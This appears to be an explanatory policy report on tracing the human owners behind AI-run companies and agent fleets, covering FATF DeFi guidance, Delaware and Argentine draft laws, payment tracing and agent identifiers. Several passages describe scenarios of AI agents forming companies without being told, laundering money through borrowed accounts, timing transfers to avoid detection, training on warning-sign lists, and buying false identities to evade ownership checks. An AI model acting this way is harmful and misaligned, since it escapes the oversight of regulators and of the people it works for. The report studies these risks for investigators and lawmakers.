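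A founder could try to give up that power. Fagan thinks American law probably forbids companies without human managers, but discusses a possible route that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has suggested. A person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws as its only member. A model law that states can adopt would dissolve the company after 90 days without members, but Fagan thinks the operating agreement could change this rule. If he is right, the company would have no owner, though the founder might still receive its money under a contract.

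The hardest case is a company that an AI founds and runs. In Knobel's example, someone asks an open-source AI system to make money, and the system sets up companies without being told to. The user may hold no shares and may not know the companies exist. The registered shareholder may be a false identity. If the law let the agent hold the shares, the ownership test would stop at the agent and never reach a human. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that legal personality for AI could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts" in this way.

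The table shows whom each test would identify if an investigator knew all the facts.

| Kind of company | Ownership test | Control test | Benefit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human uses AI to fake an identity | The human | The human | The human |
| AI forms companies for a human | The human | The human | The human |
| A human founds it, AI runs it | The founder, if they keep the shares | The founder, if they can replace the AI | Whoever takes the profits |
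| AI founds it and runs it | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody | Whoever takes the profits, if anyone does |

Fagan offers a different way to fill the gaps in the last row. In his example, a company called Parent tells an AI tool to "generate profit". Without telling Parent, the tool sets up a second company that sells medical software based on inventions the tool found. Fagan would give the second company to Parent under the doctrine of accession, which assigns a new asset to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. He argues that Parent made the more fundamental contribution by creating the tool, and that people will invest less in useful AI if they cannot keep what it earns.

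If courts accepted this, the ownership test would work even for a company founded by an AI agent, since the user or business behind the agent would own the company from the start. But someone would first have to establish which agent formed the company and whose agent it was. Where nobody can trace an agent to its creator, Fagan would generally let the first person to take control of the agent become its owner. Authorities could then tax the new owner, but this would not reveal who had profited earlier.

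### Would a benefit test find the missing person?

Knobel argues for a benefit test because people who use AI to create and run companies will probably still want the gains, especially the money, even if they avoid holding shares or making decisions. Tax Justice Network therefore wants the definition of a beneficial owner to include any human who benefits in some way from an AI-controlled company. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to receive dividends.

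The test would work well against a scheme Tyler Cowen has described, in which someone programs an AI to serve them, renounces ownership of it and enjoys its services tax-free. This person would have no shares to declare and might have arranged to have no formal power either, but would still benefit from the AI. The test would have to cover services as well as cash to catch them.

A register of people who benefit would need more than passport details. Knobel suggests collecting information on a company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments. This information could expose a person who takes profits as a loan or an inflated consultancy fee. But collecting it would require much more work from ordinary businesses, and the register would need some way to distinguish hidden owners from the staff, suppliers and lenders who benefit from every company.

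The benefit test is also less useful when an agent spends everything it earns. Suppose an agent earns £200,000 in a year and spends it all on computing power and new stock. A test that counts only payments already made would find no owner, because the computing firm was paid only as a supplier. A rule that also counts the right to future dividends would identify a shareholder who has taken nothing yet, but it would still find nobody if the agent had formed the company under a false identity and no real person had a right to the profits. A user could also let the agent reinvest for ten years and then collect everything, and would be identified only at the end.

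If the agent pays all its profits to a charity, the money leads to an organisation, but a beneficial owner has to be human. The investigator could look at the charity's managers, who may draw salaries, or at the children it feeds at school. These people may have no power over the agent and may not even know where the donation came from. The payments are still worth following, because the charity might be a front for the user. If the charity is genuine, however, calling the children beneficial owners would not help the authorities find out who was responsible.

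This is a problem for another of Knobel's suggestions, that a benefit test could help make at least one human liable for harm caused by an AI-run company. It may be fair to recover the proceeds of a fraud from someone who received them, but it would be unfair to make an unsuspecting recipient pay for all the damage. Deciding who benefits should therefore be separate from deciding who is liable.

A user who asked an agent only to "make money" is easier to identify as the beneficial owner if the profits reach the user's own account, because the user then benefits even without knowing which companies earned the money. If the profits stay in a wallet that only the agent can open, the user has made a request but received nothing. Even users who do benefit cannot report a company they have never heard of. The benefit test would therefore be more useful to an investigator tracing payments afterwards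 than to a register that relies on people to declare themselves.

### The precedent in decentralised finance

In decentralised finance (DeFi), regulators have already had to look for the person in charge of software that handles other people's money. DeFi services such as lending and currency exchange run on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically. Many of these services are presented as having nobody in charge.

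FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (July 2026) explains how countries should test that claim. FATF's standards apply to any person or company with "control or sufficient influence" over the service, never to the software itself. This includes anyone who can in practice determine or materially influence the service's key operations, and can include anyone who gains a "significant economic benefit" from them. FATF excludes returns spread widely among token holders with no influence over the service. Knobel's benefit test would need a similar limit.

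FATF lists signs of control that investigators can look for in the blockchain records and elsewhere. Several have close equivalents for AI agents:

| Sign of control over a DeFi service | Equivalent question about an agent |
|---|---|
| Power to upgrade, pause or end the code | Who can change the agent's instructions or shut it down? |
| Power to set fees and risk limits | Who sets its spending limits? |
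| Addresses that receive the fees | Where does the surplus go? |
| Signatories for the service's funds | Who can approve or block a payment? |
| Control of essential infrastructure | Who pays for and manages the servers? |

The American case against Ooki DAO shows why regulators look beyond formal arrangements. A company called bZeroX transferred control of its trading software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote using tokens. The founders advertised the move as a way to avoid regulation, but kept influence through their own tokens. In June 2023 a federal judge held that the organisation counted as a "person" under American commodities law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. The ruling is a weak precedent because the organisation never appeared in court. Still, a founder who hands a company to an AI agent but keeps the password to its instructions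 would be in a similar position to bZeroX's founders.

The DeFi test is narrower than the beneficial ownership tests. It identifies who runs a service and must therefore obtain a licence and check customers, but not who owns the money that customers put in. If an agent manages only its operator's funds, the operator may both run the service and own the money. If the agent invests for a thousand clients, the operator controls the service but the clients own most of the assets.

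FATF also accepts that countries may be unable to find out who controls a DeFi service. It divides these services into those with identifiable controllers, those whose controllers exist but are hard to identify, and those that nobody controls. Its standards cover only the first two. If a country cannot identify the controllers after making every reasonable effort, it should treat the service as if it had none. The authorities then rely on the businesses around the service, such as exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money and issuers that can freeze their stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value).

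Few countries have used the test. In a survey by FATF (2026), 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any DeFi service on their territory that met the conditions for regulation. Only 26 had assessed the risks. Four required such services to obtain a licence or register, two had licensed or registered one, and one had taken enforcement action.

Many of the 132 countries in these figures may have had no controller to find, because DeFi is highly concentrated, with the 20 largest services holding an estimated 70% or more of the funds. But countries told FATF that they lacked the technical staff to work out who had influence, and that many services had no legal form or clear home country. An agent that moves between rented servers would present the same difficulties, and a small one would attract far less attention than a large DeFi service.

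### Who can stop the agent, who instructed it and who gains?

The "controller" of an AI agent can mean the person who can stop it, the person who set its goal or the person who gains from it. Today these are often the same person. Hu and Fangting describe the usual operator of a blockchain agent as someone who "holds the owner keys, sets the objective, and harvests the surplus".

The person who sets an AI agent's goal, the person who can stop it and the person who profits from it need not be the same. The hotel trader from the earlier example might write the agents' instructions but run the agents on the servers of another firm, which can stop them, while a cousin who put up the money receives all the profits. Police who want to halt a fraud need the server firm, at least at first. A hotel with a complaint about a booking needs the trader, and a tax office will want to know about the cousin.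 A form with one space for "controller" would leave out two of the three.

The ability to stop an agent is common and, on its own, is weak evidence of ownership. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with a wallet can trade without human approval but is not independent, because operators may still shut down the models or servers it needs. A bank can also stop an agent by freezing an account, without owning the money in it. FATF takes a similar position on DeFi: an emergency stop that the service has openly disclosed for security reasons may or may not indicate control, while a secret or one-sided power often does. The ability to send the money somewhere else is a better sign of ownership. The server firm can switch off the hotel agents but should not be able to collect their earnings.

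It can be difficult to say who set the goal, because several people may have contributed. Arbel and colleagues write that an AI system's objectives come from its training, the operator's standing instructions, the user's requests and its accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes this mixture. Chesterman explains that when an algorithm makes a mistake, the law currently treats it as an extension of its user or principal, much as a writer is bound by a slip of the pen. That rule helps a court decide who is responsible for a contract, but it does not establish who owns the proceeds, since an employee may write the instructions for an agent whose profits go to the employer.

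If the operator dies, there could be nobody in any of the three roles. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent that continues to trade and pay for its own computing after its owner has died. Nothing on the blockchain records the death. The heirs might legally own the assets, but even with a will and a court order, they may lack the key needed to use the assets or stop the agent. If the agent spends its earnings on itself, nobody benefits from them.

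Hu and Fangting respond with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that would require every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then look for ways around it. In the most damaging one, an agent buys a false human identity and names that person as its heir, so the records show a verified owner who does not exist. The scenario is speculative, but it resembles Knobel's simplest case, an invented person on a register, except that no human would be using the false name.

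### Is the model's developer ever the beneficial owner?

The company that trained the model behind an agent is usually not the beneficial owner of what the agent earns. It may have shaped the agent's goals through training, and it may be able to stop the agent by cutting off access to the model. But it normally earns a fee for use of the model, as a landlord earns rent from a shop without owning the shop's takings. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it may have no way to stop the agent and may receive nothing. The developer in Knobel's example of an open-source system that forms companies would probably be in this position.

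The answer changes if the developer also operates the agent, takes a substantial share of its profits or can redirect its money. FATF includes developers among the possible controllers of DeFi services, but distinguishes those with real control from programmers who contribute without it. One of its examples is Forsage, an alleged pyramid scheme that claimed to pass all its income to users. According to FATF's account of the American case, part of the code sent funds directly to wallets that the founders controlled. An investigator who read the code and followed the payments could link the money to those wallets, even if no company document mentioned them.

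A developer might also have to compensate people whom an agent harms. Fenwick notes that American law is unclear about whether the user, the developer, the business that supplied the agent or the merchant should bear the loss from a wrong payment. But even if courts hold the developer liable for a faulty product, that does not make it the owner of the agent's assets or earnings. An ownership register that listed the developer for every agent built on its model would repeat the same few names millions of times and would seldom help anyone find the person with the money.

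## Can many agents or accounts be traced to one controller?

An investigator can often trace many agents to one controller if their accounts have the same verified owner or send money to the same place. Agent identifiers and records of who buys computing power can add to the evidence, but a nominee or a borrowed account can break most of these links. Similar behaviour is the weakest evidence because, among thousands of unrelated agents, many will behave alike by chance.

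In the earlier example of the hotel trader with 1,000 agents and 40 accounts, the controller is the person who directs the whole business and can redirect its money.

### Agent identifiers and signed permissions

An agent identifier is a credential that ties an AI agent's actions to a record of the agent and of the person answerable for it. A self-reported name is not enough. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the slow internet connection, the agent that approved the connection gave a product name and a build number, but nobody claimed the agent.

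In an early version of the idea, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information that people dealing with the instance could look up. After an incident, an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact. They thought identifiers were most worthwhile where AI systems could have a large effect, for example by making payments.

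Arbel and colleagues count this as a way to establish thin identity, the link between an action and a human. They also want thick identity, the sorting of AI systems into separate, lasting agents that the law could punish or reward directly. Thick identity is much harder to establish because agents copy themselves, merge and disappear. An investigator looking for the hotel trader mostly doesn't need it, because it doesn't matter whether 17 copies count as one agent or 17 if all their payments lead to the same person. But the investigator must still tell agents apart well enough not to blame one operator for a payment by another operator's agent.

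Newer schemes add a signed delegation, a digital record of what an agent may do and who allowed it. The trader has a private key, like the one that controls a crypto wallet, and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the trader's signatures. Before an agent starts work, the trader signs a statement such as "this agent may spend up to £500 a day from account 12 until Friday". The agent attaches the statement to each booking, and the hotel's payment company checks the signature, the limit and the date. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it can sign a narrower permission for that agent. An investigator can later follow the signatures back to the trader's key.

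Technology and payment companies began introducing such schemes in 2025. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, records a user's permission in signed "mandates". One kind sets conditions for purchases the agent will make while the user is away, and another approves a particular basket of goods at a set price. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website so the shop can distinguish an approved agent from other automated traffic.

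These schemes are mainly meant to help merchants decide whether to accept a payment. For an investigator, a signature is good evidence that the holder of a certain key authorised a certain agent, but it leads to a person only if somebody checked who held the key. The trader could also ask each friend to sign for the agents that use the friend's account. Every signature would then be genuine but would lead to a friend rather than the trader, just as the share register in the flat example led to the lawyer.

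An agent can also pay without using any of these schemes. Coinbase's x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for online services in stablecoins directly from a crypto wallet, without opening an account with the seller. Honest operators have a reason to get an identifier if merchants start to refuse agents without one, but an operator who wants to hide can look for merchants that don't require one.

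### Names on accounts

Customer due diligence is a better place to start because the trader has only 40 accounts, but each bank keeps its own customer records. If the trader's personal and company accounts are all at one bank, the bank can link them by searching its records for the same person. If the 40 accounts are spread evenly across 20 banks, each bank sees only two. No one would see the whole business unless an authority questioned all 20 banks or the banks shared information.

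Matching also depends on what banks record. People share names and spell them in different ways, so a tax or identity number is a better basis for a match. In the United States, one bank may record a person's individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number, while another records a Social Security number the same person obtained later. According to WilmerHale, FinCEN's November 2026 proposal would stop banks from accepting the taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when they identify a company's owners. The change carries out an executive order on unlawful immigration and illicit finance, but it might also prevent a few such mismatches.

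The proposal would spare banks from repeating ownership checks. This should do little harm to tracing within a single bank, because one up-to-date file covering 14 accounts links them as well as 14 identical files would.

The accounts in friends' names are harder to trace, because the customer files name the friends. The bank may hold other clues, such as a power of attorney or a record that one device logs in to several customers' accounts. Financial intelligence units, the government offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity, already watch for shared devices, according to FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. A shared device is only a warning sign, because couples share computers and an accountant may log in for dozens of clients.

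### Following the payments

Payments can link accounts even when the names on them have nothing in common. The trader presumably wants the profits, so the friends' accounts have to pass them on. If a friend's account sends nearly its whole remaining balance to the trader's company every Friday, that is hard to explain as ordinary trade. A single transfer is much weaker evidence, since the friend might be repaying a loan.

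Rules on sender data make payments easier to trace. FATF requires banks to pass on details of the payer and the recipient with cross-border transfers. In June 2025 it tightened the requirements for payments above $1,000 or €1,000, and gave countries until the end of 2030 to apply the changes. A similar obligation, known as the travel rule, covers crypto exchanges. In the EU it has applied to transfers of any size since December 2024.

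A payment carries the account holder's name, so money from a borrowed account arrives under that name even if someone else sent it. The travel rule applies to businesses, and a transfer between two wallets that people or agents run for themselves may not involve one.

Because blockchains usually show addresses instead of names, investigators use address clustering, which groups the addresses that probably belong to one holder. The best-known method relies on the fact that a single bitcoin payment can combine funds from several addresses. Suppose somebody has 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.4 at another, and pays a bill of 0.6. The payment draws on both addresses and needs a signature from the key to each, so the same person or wallet probably controls both. If a later payment combines the second address with a third, all three belong in the group. If any of them has sent bitcoin to, or received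 it from, an exchange that identified its customer, investigators may be able to put a name to the whole group.

A technique called CoinJoin defeats this method by combining strangers' payments into one transaction, which makes the strangers look like a single holder. The method also fails on Ethereum and similar blockchains because an ordinary transfer there comes from only one address. Investigators there look for other links, such as one wallet that supplied the first transaction fees for 40 new wallets, or one exchange account that receives all the proceeds. These links can also mislead, because a wallet company that pays fees for all its customers could be mistaken for the controller of thousands of unrelated wallets.

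### Invented customers and automated laundering

Customer checks can fail completely if the customer does not exist. FATF's scan, which grew out of a June 2025 roundtable, describes real cases of this. It also includes scenarios and predictions, which should be considered separately from the real cases.

In one country, criminals collected stolen identity documents and merged the victims' details with their own. They used these "hybrid" identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. In another country, fraudsters made a fake television news report to promote shares in a fraudulent company. They gathered the money in a central account and moved it into crypto wallets, using deepfakes and synthetic digital identities to pass the wallet provider's checks. This made it harder to identify the beneficial owner, but the payment trail survived, and the authorities still traced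 the funds and the fraudsters' activity.

Neither case involved an AI agent running the laundering. FATF gives examples of that in a set of four scenarios. It says several of them draw on real cases but doesn't identify which parts happened. In one scenario, agents help recruit and manage people who lend their bank accounts, then spread small payments across hundreds of these accounts. The scheme launders millions of dollars a month through online gambling and gaming. In another, agents make small purchases and transfers when the risk of detection is lowest. The first scenario resembles the hotel trader's use of friends' accounts, but on a larger scale. Both seem feasible, but they don't prove that agents have already run such networks.

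FATF expects that criminals could in the future use AI agents to launder money with minimal human oversight, rerouting payments in real time to avoid scrutiny. They might also train models on ordinary payroll and trade payments, then generate transactions that look statistically normal. FATF does not estimate how likely any of this is, or how common synthetic identities are today.

### Who pays for the computing power?

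Agents run on computers that somebody has to pay for. If all 1,000 hotel agents use one customer account at a company that sells access to AI models, that company's records link them all, whatever names are on the bank accounts. The card used to pay the bill may then lead to the trader.

Records of the chips are less useful. Arbel and colleagues point out that a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips in different parts of the world. The investigator needs the billing record, but there may be several businesses between the data centre and the trader. The trader might buy from a reseller, which buys from the model company, which rents servers from a data centre. The data centre's records would then identify only the model company. An operator who downloads a model and runs it on a home computer may leave no record beyond the purchase of the computer.

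A new American export rule requires some of these businesses to look further. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules.

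The agency narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule aims to bring remote access closer into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

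"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

Data centres must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. Suppose an Irish company wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan. The data centre could ask where the customer is headquartered and who owns it, then check the answers against company registers and published accounts. If the owner is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the data centre has to find out who owns that company, and continue until it reaches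 the company at the top. If the top company is headquartered in Shenzhen, the arrangement needs a licence even though the customer has an Irish address.

The ultimate-parent test has applied to chip exports since November 2023, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that guidance issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed that the test covers buyers outside China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and some less advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the importer must vet its own customers and prevent banned organisations from using the chips remotely.

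American export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a data centre's operator cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. It also cannot safely rely on a check made when the customer signed up, because the licence requirement applies from the time the data centre begins to provide enough computing power to a restricted company, even if the operator had no part in the original export of the chips. Operators that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence.

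The licensing test involves identifying a parent company, whereas a beneficial owner has to be a human. If a person in Shanghai personally owns all of the Irish company, the company has no corporate parent in China. Due diligence should reveal the owner, but the licensing test would depend on whether the company really has its headquarters in Ireland.

Another weakness is that customers can split their rentals among operators. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A customer that rented 10 million units from each of three unconnected operators would have 30 million in total, but each operator would apparently see an amount below the threshold. An owner who divides shares among several nominees exploits ownership thresholds in the same way.

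It is too early to know how well data centres will carry out these checks, and the agency is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. The rule would not cover the hotel trader, whose agents would use far fewer than 760 chips. But it makes sellers of computing power responsible for tracing their customers' owners, as banks already are. A government could extend that duty to smaller customers, though this would require many more checks.

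### How shared records join the 40 accounts

Investigators can combine these kinds of evidence in a graph, where each agent or account is a point and each record that connects two of them is a link. Points that are linked, either directly or through other points, form a cluster.

Suppose that 10 of the 40 accounts are in the trader's own name, 14 belong to the trader's company, and eight friends have each lent the trader two accounts. Exactly 25 agents use each account. An investigator who knows which agent uses which account can group the agents into 40 separate clusters, and each new type of record joins some of them.

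| Records available | Clusters | Agents in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents use which account | 40 | 25 |
| Also the names of the account holders | 10 | 350 |
| Also the company's true beneficial owner | 9 | 600 |
| Also regular payments from seven friends to the company | 2 | 950 |

Grouping the accounts by holder's name gives one cluster for the trader, one for the company and one for each friend. The company's ownership record then links the trader's cluster to the company's. Seven of the friends send their surplus to the company, and those payments add their 350 agents to the combined cluster. The eighth friend withdraws the money in cash and hands it over in person, so that friend's 50 agents stay separate.

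Now suppose a nominee holds the company's shares and every record names the nominee as their owner. The cluster of 950 splits into the trader's 250 agents and the 700 that lead to the company. All the other records are still accurate, but the ownership record was the only link between the two groups. The investigator can rejoin them by finding any one other link, so the trader has to hide them all. Such a link could be a bank mandate that lets the trader sign for the company, or a bill for computing power that covers agents in both groups.

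The same method can also group agents that belong to unrelated people. Suppose the trader's agents run on a popular cloud host, and so do 2,000 agents that belong to a stranger. If the investigator treats a shared server address as a link, the cluster of 950 grows to 2,950. This creates 1.9 million false pairs (950 × 2,000), each linking one of the trader's agents to one of the stranger's.

In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), an early study of bitcoin, Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues tried a rule that clustered addresses based on the change a payer receives from a payment. Before they refined it, the rule similarly put the exchange Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road into one cluster of 1.6 million addresses.

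Giving more weight to rare records is a sensible precaution. A private phone number shared by three accounts is strong evidence of a connection. A server address shared by 100,000 agents is almost no evidence, and the same is true of the address of a formation agent that hosts thousands of companies. FATF suggests that banks use network analysis to uncover laundering rings and share intelligence with one another. More sharing would help with the trader's 20 banks, but it would also spread the consequences of a false match to more banks.

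### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence

If there are no more records to follow, an investigator can look for agents that behave alike. They might buy the same kinds of room, send messages with the same wording or start work at the same minute each day. In an example from FATF, a bank suspected a company of inventing its business and asked for photographs of its premises. Image analysis found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. Because the bank already suspected the company, the resemblance was more useful than it would have been in a search of all its customers.

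Comparing every agent in a market with every other produces many mistakes. In a hypothetical market of 100,000 agents, one person controls 1,000 and each of the other 99,000 has a different controller. A test flags pairs of agents that behave so similarly that they probably have the same controller. It flags 99% of the pairs that do and 0.1% of the pairs that don't.

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 100,000 agents, that is about 5 billion pairs, of which only 499,500 have the same controller.

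| | Pairs | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same controller | 499,500 | 494,505 |
| Different controllers | 4,999,450,500 | about 4,999,450 |
| Total | 4,999,950,000 | about 5,494,000 |

Only about 9% of the 5.5 million flagged pairs are correct. The test is accurate, but unrelated pairs outnumber related ones 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true matches (the base-rate problem). For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one unrelated pair in 10,000.

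The average unrelated agent would have about 100 false matches. If the investigator linked every flagged pair in a graph, nearly all 100,000 agents would end up in one cluster.

The results are much better if the investigator starts with a lead. Suppose the police already know that one agent belongs to the ring of 1,000. Comparing it with every other agent would produce about 989 correct matches and 99 false ones, so 91% would be right. Ownership registers have also mostly helped investigators who already had a suspect.

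An investigator without a lead could also find the ring by looking for agents with unusually many matches. An agent in the ring would have about 1,090 matches, and an unrelated agent only about 100. But this works only if the test's mistakes are scattered more or less at random, which is unlikely when agents are built on the same model.

Agents that run on the same model often use similar phrases, choose similar tools and make similar mistakes, whoever runs them. They might all react the same way to a price change, or start behaving differently on the day the developer updates the model. A test for similarity would therefore partly detect the shared model.

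Suppose 20,000 of the unrelated agents use one popular model with its standard settings, and pairs of them are falsely matched 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. That adds nearly 10 million false matches, and the share of matches that are correct falls from 9% to about 3%. Each of these agents would also have about 1,080 matches, almost the same number as an agent in the real ring, so the number of matches would no longer distinguish one person's agents from those of thousands of strangers using the same model.

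Comparing agents only with others on the same model would remove some of these coincidences. Requiring a second, independent kind of evidence would work better. Suppose a payment test were as accurate as the behaviour test and its mistakes were unrelated. Flagging only the pairs that both tests link would leave about 490,000 correct matches and 5,000 false ones, so about 99% of the flags would be right. The second test would help much less if both tests could mistakenly link agents because they share a model or cloud host.

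Behaviour is also the easiest evidence for an operator to change. FATF warns that criminals can train AI on published lists of warning signs to avoid them, and the hotel trader could tell each agent to vary its wording and working hours. Finding a new friend to lend an account, or a new way to collect the money, takes more effort and involves another person who may reveal the scheme.

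## Should every company run by AI have a named human behind it?

Every company run by AI should probably have a named human behind it, because that gives investigators and courts someone to question. But this helps them find the beneficial owner only if the named person owns or controls the company, or can lead them to whoever does. Neither of the laws proposed in 2026 guarantees this. Delaware's draft requires a human contact for each AI-run company, but not the names of the people who own it. Argentina's government has promised to disclose beneficial owners, but it also wants to allow companies with no human shareholders, and it is unclear whom those companies would name.

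### How could a company end up with no humans?

In an AI-run company, an AI agent makes the management decisions. Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that existing American law might already allow such a company to exist without a human owner. In the route described earlier, the founder hands the decisions to a program and withdraws. The program needs no legal status of its own, because the company is already a legal person that can hold money and sign contracts while following the program's decisions.

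If the law dissolved a company left without members, a founder might try to keep a member on paper by having two companies own each other, like the loop John built in the earlier example.

Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that such a company could set up copies of itself in other jurisdictions. If one government tried to close it down, the copies would survive elsewhere, or the company could move its registration. LoPucki doubted that governments would stop this, because they compete for incorporation business and often do not know who controls the companies they register. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because there would be no human to imprison.

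Bayern and LoPucki wrote about what the law permits, and neither showed that a company of this kind had succeeded. Each copy would still need an address, someone to accept its formation papers and usually a bank account. But LoPucki's point about competition has held up well. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, taxes and fees from companies supply about a third of Delaware's revenue. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a meeting in June 2026 that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

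### Whose name would Delaware collect?

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. It would do so inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. An AI agent would manage the company and conduct its business. The company would have one owner, called the member, which would have to appoint a human as its representative.

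The draft would block Bayern's route for AICs. One AIC cannot own another, and an AIC that loses its member must dissolve, whatever its operating agreement says. A member can transfer only its entire interest, and only by amending the public certificate to name the new member.

An AIC's member can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. During the trial, however, each new AIC's sole member would be the successful sandbox applicant. Only an "entity" can apply, and the draft's definition of that term excludes individuals. Anyone looking for a human would therefore have to find out who owned the company or similar body that applied.

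No clause requires the applicant to name its owners. Suppose a foreign investor secretly owns Birch Trading LLC, a Delaware company. Birch forms an AIC and appoints a junior employee as its representative. The table shows what different people would learn.

| Who is asking | What they would learn |
|---|---|
| Anyone who reads the AIC's public certificate | That Birch Trading is the member |
| A business that deals with the AIC | Birch Trading's name, contact details and registration number |
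| The AIC's registered agent, which receives legal papers for it | The employee's name and contact details |
| The committee that runs the sandbox | Birch Trading's contact details, any convictions of its key personnel, and whatever else the committee requests |
| FinCEN | Nothing, since the August 2026 exemption covers both companies |
| A bank that opens an account for the AIC | The investor's name, if Birch Trading gives it truthfully |

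The certificate cannot include information beyond what the law requires, so Birch Trading could not add its owner's name. The person who signs the certificate may be a lawyer rather than the owner. The sandbox records are also closed to the public, including journalists and businesses that have lost money to the AIC. Officials may share them with state and federal agencies, grand juries and foreign regulators that supervise the applicant.

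American banks would also have trouble checking an AIC, because they must identify one person with significant responsibility for managing a company, and software manages an AIC. A bank would probably name the representative instead, who might do no more than forward letters.

The draft lets the committee design the application form and ask for any information it considers necessary. The committee could therefore fix the problem simply by requiring the names of everyone who owns or controls the applicant. This wouldn't require a change in the law, but a later committee could remove the question just as easily.

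The draft has stronger rules for recording what the AI does. The agent must document every action in a signed record, and the member must keep relevant business records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. An investigator could therefore reconstruct a suspicious payment in detail without learning who profited from it.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form makes an AI system easier to hold to account because it creates a defined target for claims. They warn that without such a form, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that one of them would help run the sandbox and the other heads Norm Ai, the firm leading work on the framework. Their involvement is a reason to look closely at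 the text. It would certainly give a victim a company to sue, but not necessarily an owner for the police to investigate.

The proposal is still a draft. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware in mid-2026 that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. If it passed, the sandbox would run for 30 months, and each test could last up to 24 months.

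### Who would Argentina disclose?

Argentina's government proposed a more permanent change in May 2026, in a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. President Javier Milei promoted it in the Financial Times as a way to create "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Milei said human shareholders would be optional but the ultimate beneficial owners would have to be disclosed. It is not obvious who these owners would be if a company had no human shareholders.

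The Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's preliminary draft of the *Ley General de Sociedades* (May 2026) would create an "automated company", which uses algorithms or AI agents for its business and needs no staff for its ordinary operations. The company must include the word "Automatizada" in its name and use its own assets to pay for any damage its systems cause. It would still have identified owners, because the draft defines every company as an agreement by "one or more persons" to contribute to a business and requires the founding document to identify them.

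But a company is also a legal person. The draft allows one single-owner company to own another, so an automated company could have no human shareholder but still have a human at the top of the ownership chain. Anyone could consult its registration file for free, but might find only the name of the next company. A duty to disclose beneficial owners would help by requiring the automated company to name that human.

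The harder case is the bill's version of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), the kind of blockchain organisation that the American courts dealt with in the Ooki case. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes this as the most autonomous form in the bill. It would still need three human roles:

- a legal representative, to sign anything that requires a person's signature
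- a promoter, who is liable without limit for the organisation's obligations at its formation
- a compliance officer, wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

None of these people has to be the beneficial owner. If the organisation has no shares, nobody meets FATF's ownership test. Someone who can rewrite the code or who holds most of the votes might meet the control test. If nobody does, a bank following FATF's steps would record a senior manager, most obviously the legal representative. The disclosure could then be just the name of someone who signs papers for a fee. PYMNTS's account of Milei's article does not define a beneficial owner or specify who would receive the information.

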